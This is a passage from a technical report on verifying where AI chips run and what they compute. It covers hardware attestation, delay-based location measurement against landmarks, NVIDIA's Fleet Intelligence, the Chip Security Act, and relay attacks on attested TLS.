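Rezabek and colleagues timed each operation 500 times and put the total for one check at roughly 0.6 seconds. A virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to produce its quote, a managed Google machine took 0.05 seconds for the TDX quote, and the comparison took 0.2 seconds. A bare-metal check would take longer, because the TDX quote took 1.1 seconds on their own bare-metal server. Adding 0.55 seconds for a physical TPM's quote and the same 0.2 seconds for the comparison gives 1.85 seconds, or about 1.3 seconds if the two quotes run in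 parallel. Any of these delays is acceptable for a check at the start of a job or every few minutes.

Availability is a bigger obstacle. Of the five clouds that Rezabek and colleagues compared, only Google's supported both scenarios, managed virtual machines and bare metal, with TDX. Amazon's didn't offer TDX, and Microsoft's offered it only in managed virtual machines. Microsoft also runs its own software layer beneath the customer's operating system, so the TDX launch measurement and the TPM's records cover different components and are hard to compare. SEV-SNP lacks the runtime registers needed for the comparison.

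Providers also have to give each virtual machine its own TPM key. If an operator clones a saved machine that already contains a key, both copies will sign with it, and a verifier won't be able to tell which one answered. Rezabek and colleagues propose a public register of TPM keys to expose such duplicates.

DCEA and POE can complement each other. A dishonest employee at a provider could run a modified hypervisor on a properly endorsed server. POE wouldn't detect this, but DCEA's bare-metal version would, because the host's measurements would change. A customer who only needs to know whose server it is can use POE, which is simpler, while one who also distrusts the host software needs DCEA.

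### Whose word the verifier is taking

All these methods depend on someone's honesty and record-keeping. The cryptography shows that a provider or inspector made a statement about a machine, but not that the statement is still true. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach call such evidence a point-in-time snapshot. A dishonest data centre operator could sell an endorsed server without resetting it, and the server would keep producing acceptable evidence from its new location. DCEA has the same weakness if the provider doesn't revoke the TPM's certificate or erase its keys when the server leaves.

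The verifier also has to trust the site's guards, because an intruder with brief access to a registered server might steal its attestation key. Quotes forged with that key would carry the server's identifier, so a registry lookup would succeed wherever the forger was.

How much this trust matters depends on who is checking whom. A hospital that rents machines from a large cloud provider may be able to take the provider's word, because they have a contract and the provider has a reputation to protect. An export-control authority that suspects a data centre's owner of moving chips cannot rely on the owner's statement, even with a valid signature, because the owner would be vouching for itself.

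Such an authority needs someone independent of the owner to vouch for the machine. POE's format already allows the signer to be a different organisation from the owner. An inspectorate could visit the site, read each server's identifier, and sign endorsements that expire before its next visit. For machines outside the large clouds, Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted certifier could combine hardware attestation with tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records. Such enclosures would give the inspectorate some evidence of what happened between visits. During its visits, the inspectorate could also compile the list of GPUs installed at the site.

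## Measuring where the machine is

A signed record of a machine's location can be out of date a day later, and a site owner may have reason to lie. A verifier can instead measure the machine's position from the travel time of a network signal. This is much less precise than a satellite fix, but an operator can't reduce the travel time below the limit set by the speed of light.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

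Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. In delay-based location, a server at a known position, called a landmark, sends the machine a nonce and times the reply. The signal has to travel both ways, so a round trip of t milliseconds gives an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ 200 × t/2 = 100t km

Most earlier schemes of this kind were meant to check where cloud companies kept their customers' data. Brass and Aarne proposed such a scheme for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

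Each landmark's measurement places the machine inside a circle around that landmark, so several measurements together place it where the circles overlap. Suppose an operator claims its machine is at (200, 100) on a flat map marked in kilometres. Three landmarks each send many challenges and keep the fastest reply, because congestion and detours can only slow a signal down.

| Landmark | Position | Fastest round trip | Greatest possible distance | Distance to the claimed site |
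|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 2.5 ms | 250 km | 224 km |
| B | (400, 0) | 2.5 ms | 250 km | 224 km |
| C | (200, 300) | 2.2 ms | 220 km | 200 km |

The machine's true position (x, y) has to satisfy all three limits:

x² + y² ≤ 250²

(x − 400)² + y² ≤ 250²

(x − 200)² + (y − 300)² ≤ 220²

The remaining region is a triangle with bulging sides, about 70 km from north to south and 72 km from east to west. It covers roughly 2,800 km², slightly more than Luxembourg, and contains the claimed site. A site at (200, 0), 100 km further south, satisfies the limits from A and B but is 300 km from C, too far for a reply in 2.2 ms. The verifier can reject that site, but it can't tell the claimed building from any other in the region.

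*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested the method on rented GPUs using RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement probes. For a B200, a recent NVIDIA data-centre GPU, the nearest probe measured a delay of 0.79 ms, which puts the machine within a 79 km radius of that probe. Together, the probes placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. For an older V100, the smallest radius was 298 km, and the probes placed the machine within 270 km of its claimed site.

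An attempt with fewer landmarks did much worse. Only 30 of the 48 landmarks gave a measurement, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, so the test couldn't distinguish Sofia, the claimed site, from Reykjavik. Precision therefore depends mostly on having a landmark nearby. None of these tests included a host that tried to cheat.

### Why a slow reply proves nothing

An operator can delay or reroute a reply, but can't make it arrive sooner than light could have made the trip. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the machine is near the landmark, while a slow reply only sets a maximum distance. For example, if a landmark in a city where the chip is forbidden gets its reply after 40 ms, the chip could be 4,000 km away or in the next street.

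Replies can also be slow when nobody is delaying them on purpose. IAPS gives average round trips of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

To show that a chip is outside a forbidden area, an authority needs the chip to reply quickly to a landmark far enough from that area. For example, Qingdao in China is about 600 km from Seoul. A chip that answers a landmark in Seoul within 5 ms is at most 500 km away, so it can't be in Qingdao. An answer that takes 7 ms doesn't rule out Qingdao, so the authority has to investigate in some other way.

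This is harder near borders. The Russian city of Kaliningrad is only about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply in under 1 ms to rule out Kaliningrad as the machine's location. IAPS estimates that an operator could lease a dedicated fibre between the two cities for $7,800 to $117,000 a month.

Location methods that estimate a distance from typical internet delays, rather than only setting an upper limit, are easier to fool. IAPS cites an experiment in which attackers added delay, moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 km and had a 74% chance of escaping detection. Leased fibre can make a machine seem closer than it is, because it avoids the congestion included in typical delays. Neither trick produces a falsely small circle if the verifier uses only the 100t rule, because extra delay enlarges the circle and private fibre still carries signals at no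 more than about 200 km per millisecond.

Radio is an exception, since it travels through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. An operator with a chain of microwave towers could be 50% farther away than the fibre rule allows. A cautious verifier can use 150t km, but then an honest operator's machine must reply faster to pass. Based on its own trials with real delays, IAPS expects honest operators' machines to fail this stricter test often, perhaps more than half the time.

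The verifier also has to trust the landmarks. One probe in the B200 test reported a time that was physically impossible from its registered position, and Alpay and Alpay discarded it. A deliberate attack would be harder to spot. According to IAPS, earlier research found that an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated location by about 700 km.

### Why a quote is too slow to time

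The machine must sign its reply, because otherwise any computer near the landmark could send it. Signing takes time, and the landmark measures only the total of signing and travel time, so each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the radius. If signing added 1 ms to every reply in the example, the three radii would grow to 350, 350 and 320 km, and the region would be about 300 km across instead of 70 km.

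Hardware quotes take much longer than that. The table converts the TDX timings from Rezabek and colleagues into distances. For a machine with an NVIDIA H200, it adds a figure from *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system for running AI on protected CPUs and GPUs.

| Operation | Average time | Distance it adds |
|---|---|---|
| TDX quote on Google's cloud | 0.05 s | 5,000 km |
| TDX quote on a bare-metal server | 1.1 s | 110,000 km |
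| Attestation of a TDX guest and its H200 GPU | 1.16 s | 116,000 km |

No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the last two rows rule out nothing at all.

Subtracting the average processing time doesn't solve the problem. The H200 measurements had a standard deviation of 31 ms, which corresponds to 3,100 km. More seriously, the operator's machine might be faster than the verifier assumes. If the verifier subtracted 1.1 seconds and the machine needed only 0.05 seconds, the operator would have more than a second to spare, enough for a signal to cross the world and return several times.

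The slow and fast steps should therefore be separate:

1. When the guest starts, it generates a key pair and has a quote certify the public half, as it does for inference receipts. Nobody times this step.
2. A landmark sends a nonce, starts its clock, and stops it when the signed reply arrives.
3. The verifier checks that the quote certifies the key, and that the key signed the reply.

An ordinary elliptic-curve signature takes well under 0.1 ms on a server processor, so it adds less than 10 km to the distance estimate. The landmark measures the round-trip time, so the guest's clock doesn't matter. The host still carries the messages and can delay them, but a delay only weakens the operator's own evidence.

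### What happens if the key can be used elsewhere

The timed reply locates the key, so it locates the machine only if the key can't leave it. Suppose the guest's software lets an operator export the private key. The operator could copy it to a cheap server beside the landmark and move the GPUs to another country. The server would answer in a fraction of a millisecond, the quote would be genuine and every signature would be valid, but the GPUs would not be near the landmark.

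Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that protecting the private key is the main security problem for any scheme in which chips attest their own location. In a confidential virtual machine, the measured code must create the key in protected memory and never write it to disk or export it. The verifier should also reject a virtual machine that the host is allowed to migrate to another server while it runs, because the key would move with it. A forged quote would be just as damaging, since it could certify a key that never existed inside a TEE.

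As long as the key stays in the machine, timing the reply prevents the relay attacks that ordinary quotes are vulnerable to. A helper beside the landmark could forward the nonce to the distant machine, but the reply would arrive too late.

This protection covers only the processor that holds the key. If the guest's key is in the CPU and the host relays GPU traffic to another building, the landmark measures the distance to the CPU. To locate the GPU, the GPU itself would have to answer a timed challenge with its own key, as IAPS proposed.

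Many rented GPUs offer no such key. Alpay and Alpay instead use a physical fingerprint, a map of how long each part of the GPU takes to reach memory. The map stayed stable through six hours at full load, but their evidence doesn't support their claim that it defeats relays because a helper elsewhere couldn't reproduce it. One full scan takes about 2.5 seconds, far too long for a timed reply, and in the B200 test the probes timed an open network port on the host, not the GPU. A hash joins the fingerprint and the timing result in one certificate, but it doesn't show that the GPU and the port are in the same building.

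### Cost and precision

IAPS compared three families of methods:

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | 3 to 100 m | Cheap to spoof, poor reception indoors |
| Mobile towers and similar network data | 50 to 500 m in most cities | Insecure protocols, usually needs an antenna |
| Delay to landmarks | 10 to 1,000 km | Needs many secure landmarks |

It judged delay the most promising method because delay resists spoofing better than the others and probably needs no new hardware on the chip. It estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites the same proposal but gives a much higher cost of under $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. The larger estimate looks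 safer for planning because the method needs dense landmarks to be precise.

IAPS expected delay measurements to deter companies that fear getting caught and to make large-scale smuggling more expensive, particularly if a registry recorded where each chip should be. It didn't claim that the scheme would stop a determined state. A few landmarks would be enough for a region far from any restricted country, while parts of East Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each major city.

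Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, and note that a rudimentary version already exists for NVIDIA's H100. The method can't follow a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip needs power and a network connection to reply. But it would expose a non-working replica, which can fool inspectors, because a replica can't sign a challenge. In 2026, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of using such replicas, with copied serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers already smuggled to China.

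### NVIDIA's location software

In December 2025, Reuters reported in a story carried by The Standard that NVIDIA had built location software and demonstrated it privately. The software would use the GPU's confidential computing features and the communication delay between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers to indicate which country a chip was in. Customers could choose whether to install it, and it would be available first on Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA also described its planned monitoring service as opt-in.

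NVIDIA has since released the service as Fleet Intelligence. It is free, and NVIDIA publishes the source code of the agent, the program customers install on their servers. The agent collects a signed report of each GPU's firmware and configuration, and an NVIDIA service checks it. NVIDIA says in its release announcement that customers can view GPUs grouped by site, but it describes no delay measurement or signed position. A valid Fleet Intelligence signature is therefore evidence that a GPU is genuine and unaltered, but not in itself evidence of where it is.

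There is another obstacle to using the service with a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, a page of the agent's documentation, limits the agent's attestation to Blackwell and newer GPUs in systems that are not in confidential computing mode. This excludes GPUs that use that mode to protect model weights.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) based outside the United States to use the software, which had been optional. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA also plans physical inspections. NVIDIA would use the service to verify identities and locations when the Bureau of Industry and Security,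 the US export-control agency, conducts inspections. NVIDIA hasn't disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make chip location verification a legal requirement. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts NVIDIA among its members, objected that the requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable.

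Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, gives a different account of NVIDIA's view. He says its representatives told him privately that they could comply, though they put nothing in writing, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). NVIDIA hasn't confirmed this.

By November, the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to keep it in the final text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress still had to pass the act, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the bill's chances were good.

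The law might not lead to delay measurements, however. Eastland writes that the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Infobae lists three acceptable methods: inspections, sworn company statements and signals from the chip. It also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found signals to be the cheapest. Chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, but the bill wouldn't let anyone switch off a diverted chip.

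### Satellite receivers and mobile networks

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the signals it picks up, then reports the result. The civilian GPS signal is unencrypted, so a nearby transmitter can imitate it. IAPS cites one demonstration that cost researchers about $200 and another in which a University of Texas team steered an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong.

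The receiver also sits outside the TEE, so the host could alter its readings before they reach the guest for inclusion in the quote. A receiver that signed its readings would prevent this, but it would still sign readings based on a false radio signal. Encrypted military signals are harder to imitate, but civilian data centres can't use them, and an operator might still record genuine signals at an approved site and replay them elsewhere. Reception is also poor inside a metal-filled building.

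Evidence of location can come from a mobile carrier instead of the operator. The carrier knows which towers a modem has reached and how strong the signals were, so it can state roughly where the modem is. But this doesn't establish where the processor is, because an operator could leave the modem in the approved building and connect it over the internet to a server abroad. IAPS also points to the long record of attacks on the protocols that carriers use, and to a demonstration that faked this kind of location for less than $120.

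Both methods can still expose careless operators. If a satellite reading puts a machine in Frankfurt but a landmark in Frankfurt can't get a reply from it in under 20 ms, an auditor has reason to visit. Agreement between the two methods is less informative, because anyone able to defeat the delay test can probably also afford a $200 transmitter to fake the satellite reading.

Satellites could also improve delay measurements. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests sending the landmarks' challenges over satellite links or placing landmarks on satellites. The signals would avoid the internet's indirect routes, but data centres would need antennas and somebody would have to pay for satellite access.

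### Sealing the machine while it computes

A nearby machine can send its work to a larger one far away and pass the answer back. A verifier who trusts the TEE can rule this out by reading the measured code. Otherwise, inspectors could put a small device of their own on the machine's network connection and have it isolate the machine during the job. It would work as follows:

1. The device answers the landmarks' timed challenges with its own key, which establishes where it is.
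2. The user sends the machine an encrypted input and a nonce. The machine needs a second key, held by the device, to read the input.
3. The device cuts the machine off from the network, hands over the key, and signs the time and its location.
4. The machine computes the answer and gives the device a hash of it.
5. The device signs the hash, the nonce and the time, then reconnects the machine.

The machine can't use outside computation before step 3, because it can't yet read the input, or after step 4, because the hash has fixed the answer, so the computation must have taken place inside the seal. The device can't measure how much of the time between those steps the machine spent working, so the signed times give only an upper limit on the computing time.

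Measured software in the guest could close the network in the same way, without an extra device. But only a physical seal around the CPU and GPUs stops the host from relaying GPU traffic to another building.

The seal fails if the machine has a hidden cable or radio, so inspectors have to examine the machine as well as the device. They also need to know that the machine is next to the device and not at the end of a long fibre. The device could time the machine's replies, since each microsecond of round trip corresponds to 100 m of fibre, but software on an ordinary server may reply too slowly for the timing to be useful. A model spread over many machines needs one seal around all of them, and a chat service would have to handle requests in batches because nothing can enter or leave during a run.

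Scher and Thiergart describe a related design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG). A secure processor sits beside the AI chip and can control which other chips it communicates with. A tamper-detecting enclosure surrounds both and could destroy the AI chip if someone tried to open the enclosure. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

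## Joining the three claims and checking the result

When a job is ready to run, the guest has a hash of the job specification, a root hash of the weights, a signed report from each GPU and some evidence of the machine's location. Several devices signed these items, so the verifier needs a reason to believe that they all describe one run on one machine. The guest can link them in a single quote whose report data commits to every item. Alternatively, each device can include the other devices' public keys in the evidence it signs.

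### Single quotes and linked evidence

A single quote is enough if all the evidence exists before the guest requests it and the verifier trusts the measured guest to have collected the evidence properly. As a simple example, Meta's guest checks its GPU's report at boot and shuts down if the check fails, so a verifier who accepts the guest's measurements doesn't have to examine the GPU separately.

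Linked evidence is necessary when some of the evidence comes after the quote, such as receipts for individual answers, or describes something the guest can't inspect. Evidence about the host's software, for example, has to come from a TPM.

The links have to run in both directions. Suppose inspectors put a sealing device on a machine's network cable, and the guest's quote contains the device's public key. A guest in another building could include the same key, because anyone can copy a public key. The device must therefore also sign a statement containing the guest's key, and only for the machine on its own cable. If the device can't tell which machine that is, the link doesn't prove where the guest is running.

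*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger link on Intel SGX machines. It also collects evidence about the program that calls the enclave, because a tampered program can call a genuine enclave. A trusted background program, the daemon, measures the caller, and the TPM signs the result. The daemon has its own small enclave. This enclave and the application's enclave each get a secret key from the processor, and the keys match only if both enclaves run on the same machine and the same developer signed them. The application's enclave uses its key to check the daemon's evidence, so evidence relayed from another machine fails. But the verifier now has to trust the bootloader, the Linux kernel and the daemon, and the design assumes that nobody can alter the kernel after boot.

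### A complete example

A verifier wants evidence that the contract-summarising job described earlier is running on the approved weights in Frankfurt. The operator has a TDX machine with one GPU. The two sides proceed as follows:

1. At startup, the guest generates a session key pair. Its launcher compares the job specification's hash with MROWNERCONFIG and extends RTMR3 with the root hash of the weights.
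2. The verifier sends a 32-byte nonce.
3. Three landmarks each send a random challenge and time the guest's signed reply. Each landmark then signs a statement containing the verifier's nonce, the guest's public key, the fastest round trip and the time of the measurement.
4. The guest requests a GPU report, using a hash of the nonce and its own public key as the GPU's nonce.
5. The guest writes the claims document, hashes it and requests a quote.

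Each landmark needs to send its own random challenge. If the guest only had to sign the verifier's nonce, it could do so once and send the signature ahead to a helper beside each landmark, and the helpers would then reply almost instantly.

Here is the claims document in its canonical encoding, with invented and shortened values:

```
{"gpu":"5b0e...","job":"c27a...","key":"83f1...","location":"e90d...","nonce":"7a16...","weights":"2f4c..."}
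```

| Entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| gpu | Hash of the GPU's signed report |
| job | Hash of the job specification |
| key | Public half of the guest's session key pair |
| location | Hash of the three landmark statements |
| nonce | The verifier's nonce |
| weights | Root of the weights' hash tree |

Each full value is 32 bytes, written as 64 hexadecimal characters, so the whole text is 450 bytes long. SHA-512 reduces it to exactly the 64 bytes that the field holds:

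report data = SHA-512(claims document)

The guest sends the quote, the claims document, the register log, the job specification, the GPU report and the landmark statements.

As a small example, suppose each entry is two digits and the remainder after division by 97 stands in for SHA-512. The entries 12, 34, 56, 78, 90 and 21 form the number 123456789021, which leaves a remainder of 27. If someone changes the location entry from 78 to 79, the remainder becomes 36. The signed quote still contains 27, so the comparison fails.

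Now suppose that the machine is really in another city. The operator has genuine landmark statements about a different machine, which is in Frankfurt, and tries to pass them off as its own. The check that fails depends on how the operator makes the switch:

| What the operator does | Which check fails |
|---|---|
| Replaces the statements after the quote | Their hash doesn't match the location entry |
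| Replaces the statements and updates the location entry | The document's hash doesn't match report data |
| Gives the false statements to the honest guest before the quote | The statements contain the other machine's public key |
| Modifies the guest so that it also copies the other machine's public key into the document | The guest's measurements don't match the approved ones |

The hardware's signature is valid in all four cases, so a verifier who checked only the signature would accept every one of them.

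A false weights entry is harder to get past the verifier because RTMR3 still holds the root hash that the launcher recorded. If an attacker took over the program that answers requests and committed to a new claims document with a different root hash, that hash would not match the one in RTMR3.

### V-PEA: software and location in one TPM quote

An IETF draft already puts software identity and location under one signature, although it uses a TPM instead of a TEE. Krishnan (2026), in *V-PEA*, describes a server with a TPM, a location sensor and a small program, the agent, that collects the evidence. A TPM quote has a field called qualifying data, which works like report data. In the May 2026 version, the agent fills it with this value:

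```
SHA-256(JCS({K, S, L, p, n, t, A}))
```

JCS is a canonical encoding for JSON. The inputs are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Name in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| K | Public half of the TPM's signing key | tpm-ak |
| S | Hash of that key and the sensor's identifiers, such as its serial number | geolocation-id-hash |
| L | Hash of the latitude, longitude and accuracy, or of a zero-knowledge proof | geolocation-proof-hash |
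| p | Which of those two forms the evidence takes | privacy-technique |
| n | Fresh random value from the relying party | nonce |
| t | Time at which the agent assembled the evidence | timestamp |
| A | Hash of the agent's program file | target-environment-image-digest |

The zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that the machine is inside an approved zone without learning its coordinates. The TPM signs the sealed value together with its boot registers, and the verifier recomputes the value and compares it with the signed one. If an operator combines the location from one machine with the agent's hash from another, the comparison fails.

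The seal doesn't prove that the location is true, because a TPM will seal a spoofed position as readily as a real one. Krishnan acknowledges this and assumes that somebody has established the sensor's integrity by other means, such as a hardware inventory. The hash of the sensor's identifiers records which sensor belongs with the TPM, but doesn't show that the sensor is attached to it. The reference implementation even lists a configuration file as a fallback after mobile and satellite sensors.

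A mobile carrier can add its own signature to the location, but that signature covers only the location data, not the nonce or the TPM's key. An operator could therefore save a signed position from the approved site and attach it to later evidence, and only the agent's code would prevent this. Krishnan recommends treating a carrier's statement as corroboration and combining it with satellite evidence in high-stakes cases.

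V-PEA's formula also doesn't include the AI job or its weights. The software hash identifies the agent on the host, and the draft leaves linking that agent to individual workloads to other work. A designer could put a hash of V-PEA's evidence in the location entry of the claims document, but would then have to show that the TPM and the confidential virtual machine are in the same server, which is the problem DCEA is meant to solve.

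The June version of *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is still an individual draft, meaning no IETF working group has adopted it.

### The verifier's procedure

For the worked example, the verifier goes through nine steps:

| Step | What the verifier does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Certificates and revocation | Checks the quote's signature, follows its certificates to the chip vendor and looks them up in current revocation lists | Bad signature, unknown root, revoked certificate or expired list |
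| 2. Firmware version | Compares the version with the policy's minimum | Version too old, or no vendor signature behind it |
| 3. Debug setting | Reads ATTRIBUTES on TDX or the guest policy on SEV-SNP | The host may debug or migrate the guest |
| 4. Measurements | Compares the launch measurement, RTMR0 to RTMR2 and MROWNERCONFIG with approved values | Any value missing from the approved list |
| 5. Register log | Repeats the log's hashes and compares the result with RTMR3 | Different result, unknown entry or a second set of weights |
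| 6. Claims document | Hashes the document and compares it with report data, then checks each entry against its file or register, and the GPU report against NVIDIA's reference values | Any mismatch, or an empty, unknown or repeated entry |
| 7. Location evidence | Checks the landmarks' signatures and the guest's key, then calculates the possible region | Wrong key, unknown landmark or a region that includes a forbidden place |
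| 8. Freshness | Looks for its own nonce and checks the age of each item | Wrong or reused nonce, or an item past its age limit |
| 9. Decision | Applies the policy and records the result | Any earlier step failed or didn't finish |

The verifier has to run these checks on its own computer. Google's tutorial runs them inside the machine under test for demonstration, but a tampered guest could print "OK" whatever the result. The tutorial turns on revocation checks with a separate option, which an engineer could forget to include. One of the tutorial's tools prints nothing when it succeeds, so a script has to read the exit code.

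The source of the firmware version number matters. WhatsApp's client originally relied on the version that the firmware reported for itself, so an attacker who had compromised old firmware could make it report a newer one. After an audit by Trail of Bits, Meta switched to the version in the AMD-signed certificate for the chip's signing key.

A missing value has to count as a failed check. Cocos AI is an open-source system for running AI jobs in confidential virtual machines. In August 2026 its developers disclosed that it could accept an SEV-SNP report with empty or missing report data (Sardar, Dubeyko et al., *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, 2026). They rated the flaw 9.1 on a 10-point severity scale. Without report data, nothing ties the hardware's signature to the nonce, the session key or any of the three claims.

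A client should also withhold its data until the evidence passes. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies gateways that forward requests to language models, and reports that existing attested gateways are verified only after the client has sent its request. In the paper's own design, AEGIS, the client sends the request only after verification, and the gateway adds about 6 milliseconds per request.

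Some checks fail for innocent reasons. Sokolov's checking program gives separate verdicts for evidence that contradicts the reference values and evidence that has gone stale. An authority could request a new quote if the old one is stale, and send an inspector if the evidence contradicts the reference values.

### How old each claim is

If the quote, the GPU report and the landmark statements all contain the verifier's nonce, the verifier can tell the maximum age of all three using only its own clock. Suppose it chooses and sends the nonce at 12:00:00 and receives all the evidence at 12:00:06. Nobody could have signed a statement containing the nonce before the verifier chose it, so all three are at most six seconds old.

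The launcher may have checked the job and the weights weeks earlier. For the time since then, the verifier has to rely on the register log and the guest's code.

If the landmark statements didn't contain the nonce, an operator could collect them at the approved site, move the server and present them afterwards. The session key would offer some protection, because it exists only in protected memory. If the server lost power during the move, the key would disappear and the old statements would contain the wrong key. But an operator could keep the server running on a battery, so the verifier should repeat the location measurement, for example every hour.

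Regular checks produce a history, and Krishnan suggests a way to protect it by deriving each nonce from all the earlier evidence:

chain(n) = SHA-256(chain(n − 1) ‖ SHA-256(evidence(n)))

nonce(n) = HMAC(secret, n ‖ chain(n − 1))

HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key. Only the verifier knows the key, so the operator can't predict the next nonce. If someone later deletes or edits one hour's evidence, an auditor who recomputes the chain will get a different final value.

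### When the connection goes to another machine

Clients often receive a quote over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In the attested TLS designs discussed here, the server sends the quote during the handshake that sets up the connection. If the quote passes, the client sends its secrets over that connection. In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed two ways those secrets can go to the wrong machine.

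Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) studied diversion attacks in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*. Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF draft both send attestation evidence in place of the server's ordinary certificate. The client then learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is, so an attacker can divert the connection to another machine that runs the same approved software. This is useful to an attacker who can extract secrets from that machine, for instance by tampering with its hardware. If the client also checks an ordinary certificate, it learns whose server it is. In the worked example, the location evidence would also expose a diversion to another city.

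In a relay attack, the client connects to the attacker's own machine, which passes on a genuine quote from an honest one. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven bindings, which are values that a server can put in report data to tie its quote to the connection. They modelled each one in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol, and found that all seven were vulnerable:

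| Binding | What report data contains | Where developers used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, originally |
| 2 | A separate attestation nonce from the client | None named |
| 3 | The early exporter, a value derived from the client's first message | None named |
| 4 | The server's public key | None named |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | None named |
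| 6 | Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype and Meta's updated specification |
| 7 | Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An early version of an IETF draft |

None of these values includes a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. An attacker can forward a nonce to the honest machine and get back a quote that contains it. The early exporter has the same weakness, since the attacker can forward the client's first message too. A public key works better, but only while the private half stays inside the TEE. An attacker who obtains the private half can impersonate the honest machine and complete the handshake.

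The property that a binding should provide is:

Client(e, s) ∧ Server(e, t) → s = t

If a client accepts evidence e on a connection with secret s, and a server produced e on a connection with secret t, then s must equal t. TLS normally creates its secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In a small example, everyone starts from the number 5 and keeps only remainders after division by 23. The client's private number is 6, the honest server's is 15 and the attacker's is 3. The attacker sends both sides the remainder of 5³, which is 10. The client then calculates 10⁶, which leaves 6, and the server calculates 10¹⁵, which leaves 5. The secrets differ, but the client can't tell, because the quote isn't bound to either one.

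Sardar and colleagues distinguish three levels of binding. At level 1, the quote matches the Diffie-Hellman secret. At level 2, it matches the key that protects the end of the client's handshake, and at level 3 it matches the key that encrypts the client's actual data. Each level implies the ones below it. A quote sent during the handshake can reach level 2 at most.

MITRE's public vulnerability record, *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), rates the severity of the flaw in Cocos AI at 7.5. According to the record, an attacker must first extract the session's private key through physical access, a side channel or a similar processor flaw. The record's description lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable, but the field that automatic scanners read leaves out 0.8.2. No patch existed when the record appeared in March 2026.

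Sardar and colleagues add that an attacker might not need to break into the TEE. Software in the guest usually generates the session key, and the key could be predictable if the random number generator is faulty or someone has cloned the virtual machine. They cite AMD Zen 5 processors that could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. The quote would still be valid, because the hardware signs the public key without checking how the guest generated it.

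The developers of Cocos AI accepted the finding. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina write that their protocol is secure as long as the private key never leaves the TEE, but that it shouldn't depend on that assumption alone. They plan to add the researchers' proposed fix, which ties the evidence to the handshake and reaches level 2. They then plan to explore attestation after the handshake.

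Others responded in the summer of 2026. The Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype was archived in July, and the IETF draft was withdrawn the next day. Edgeless Systems published a security advisory that month. In September, Privasys, another affected developer, moved to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable in their September draft.

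Some press reports, such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, presented the result as a problem for confidential computing in general. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a reply from a company in the field, argues that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, but not the hardware or remote attestation itself. The evidence supports this narrower reading, since the attacks exploit what the server puts in report data and leave the hardware's signature intact.

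Forwarding traffic also does not compromise secrecy in one common case, where the attacker only relays encrypted data and the TLS connection ends inside the approved guest. The session keys then stay in the guest, as *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) points out.

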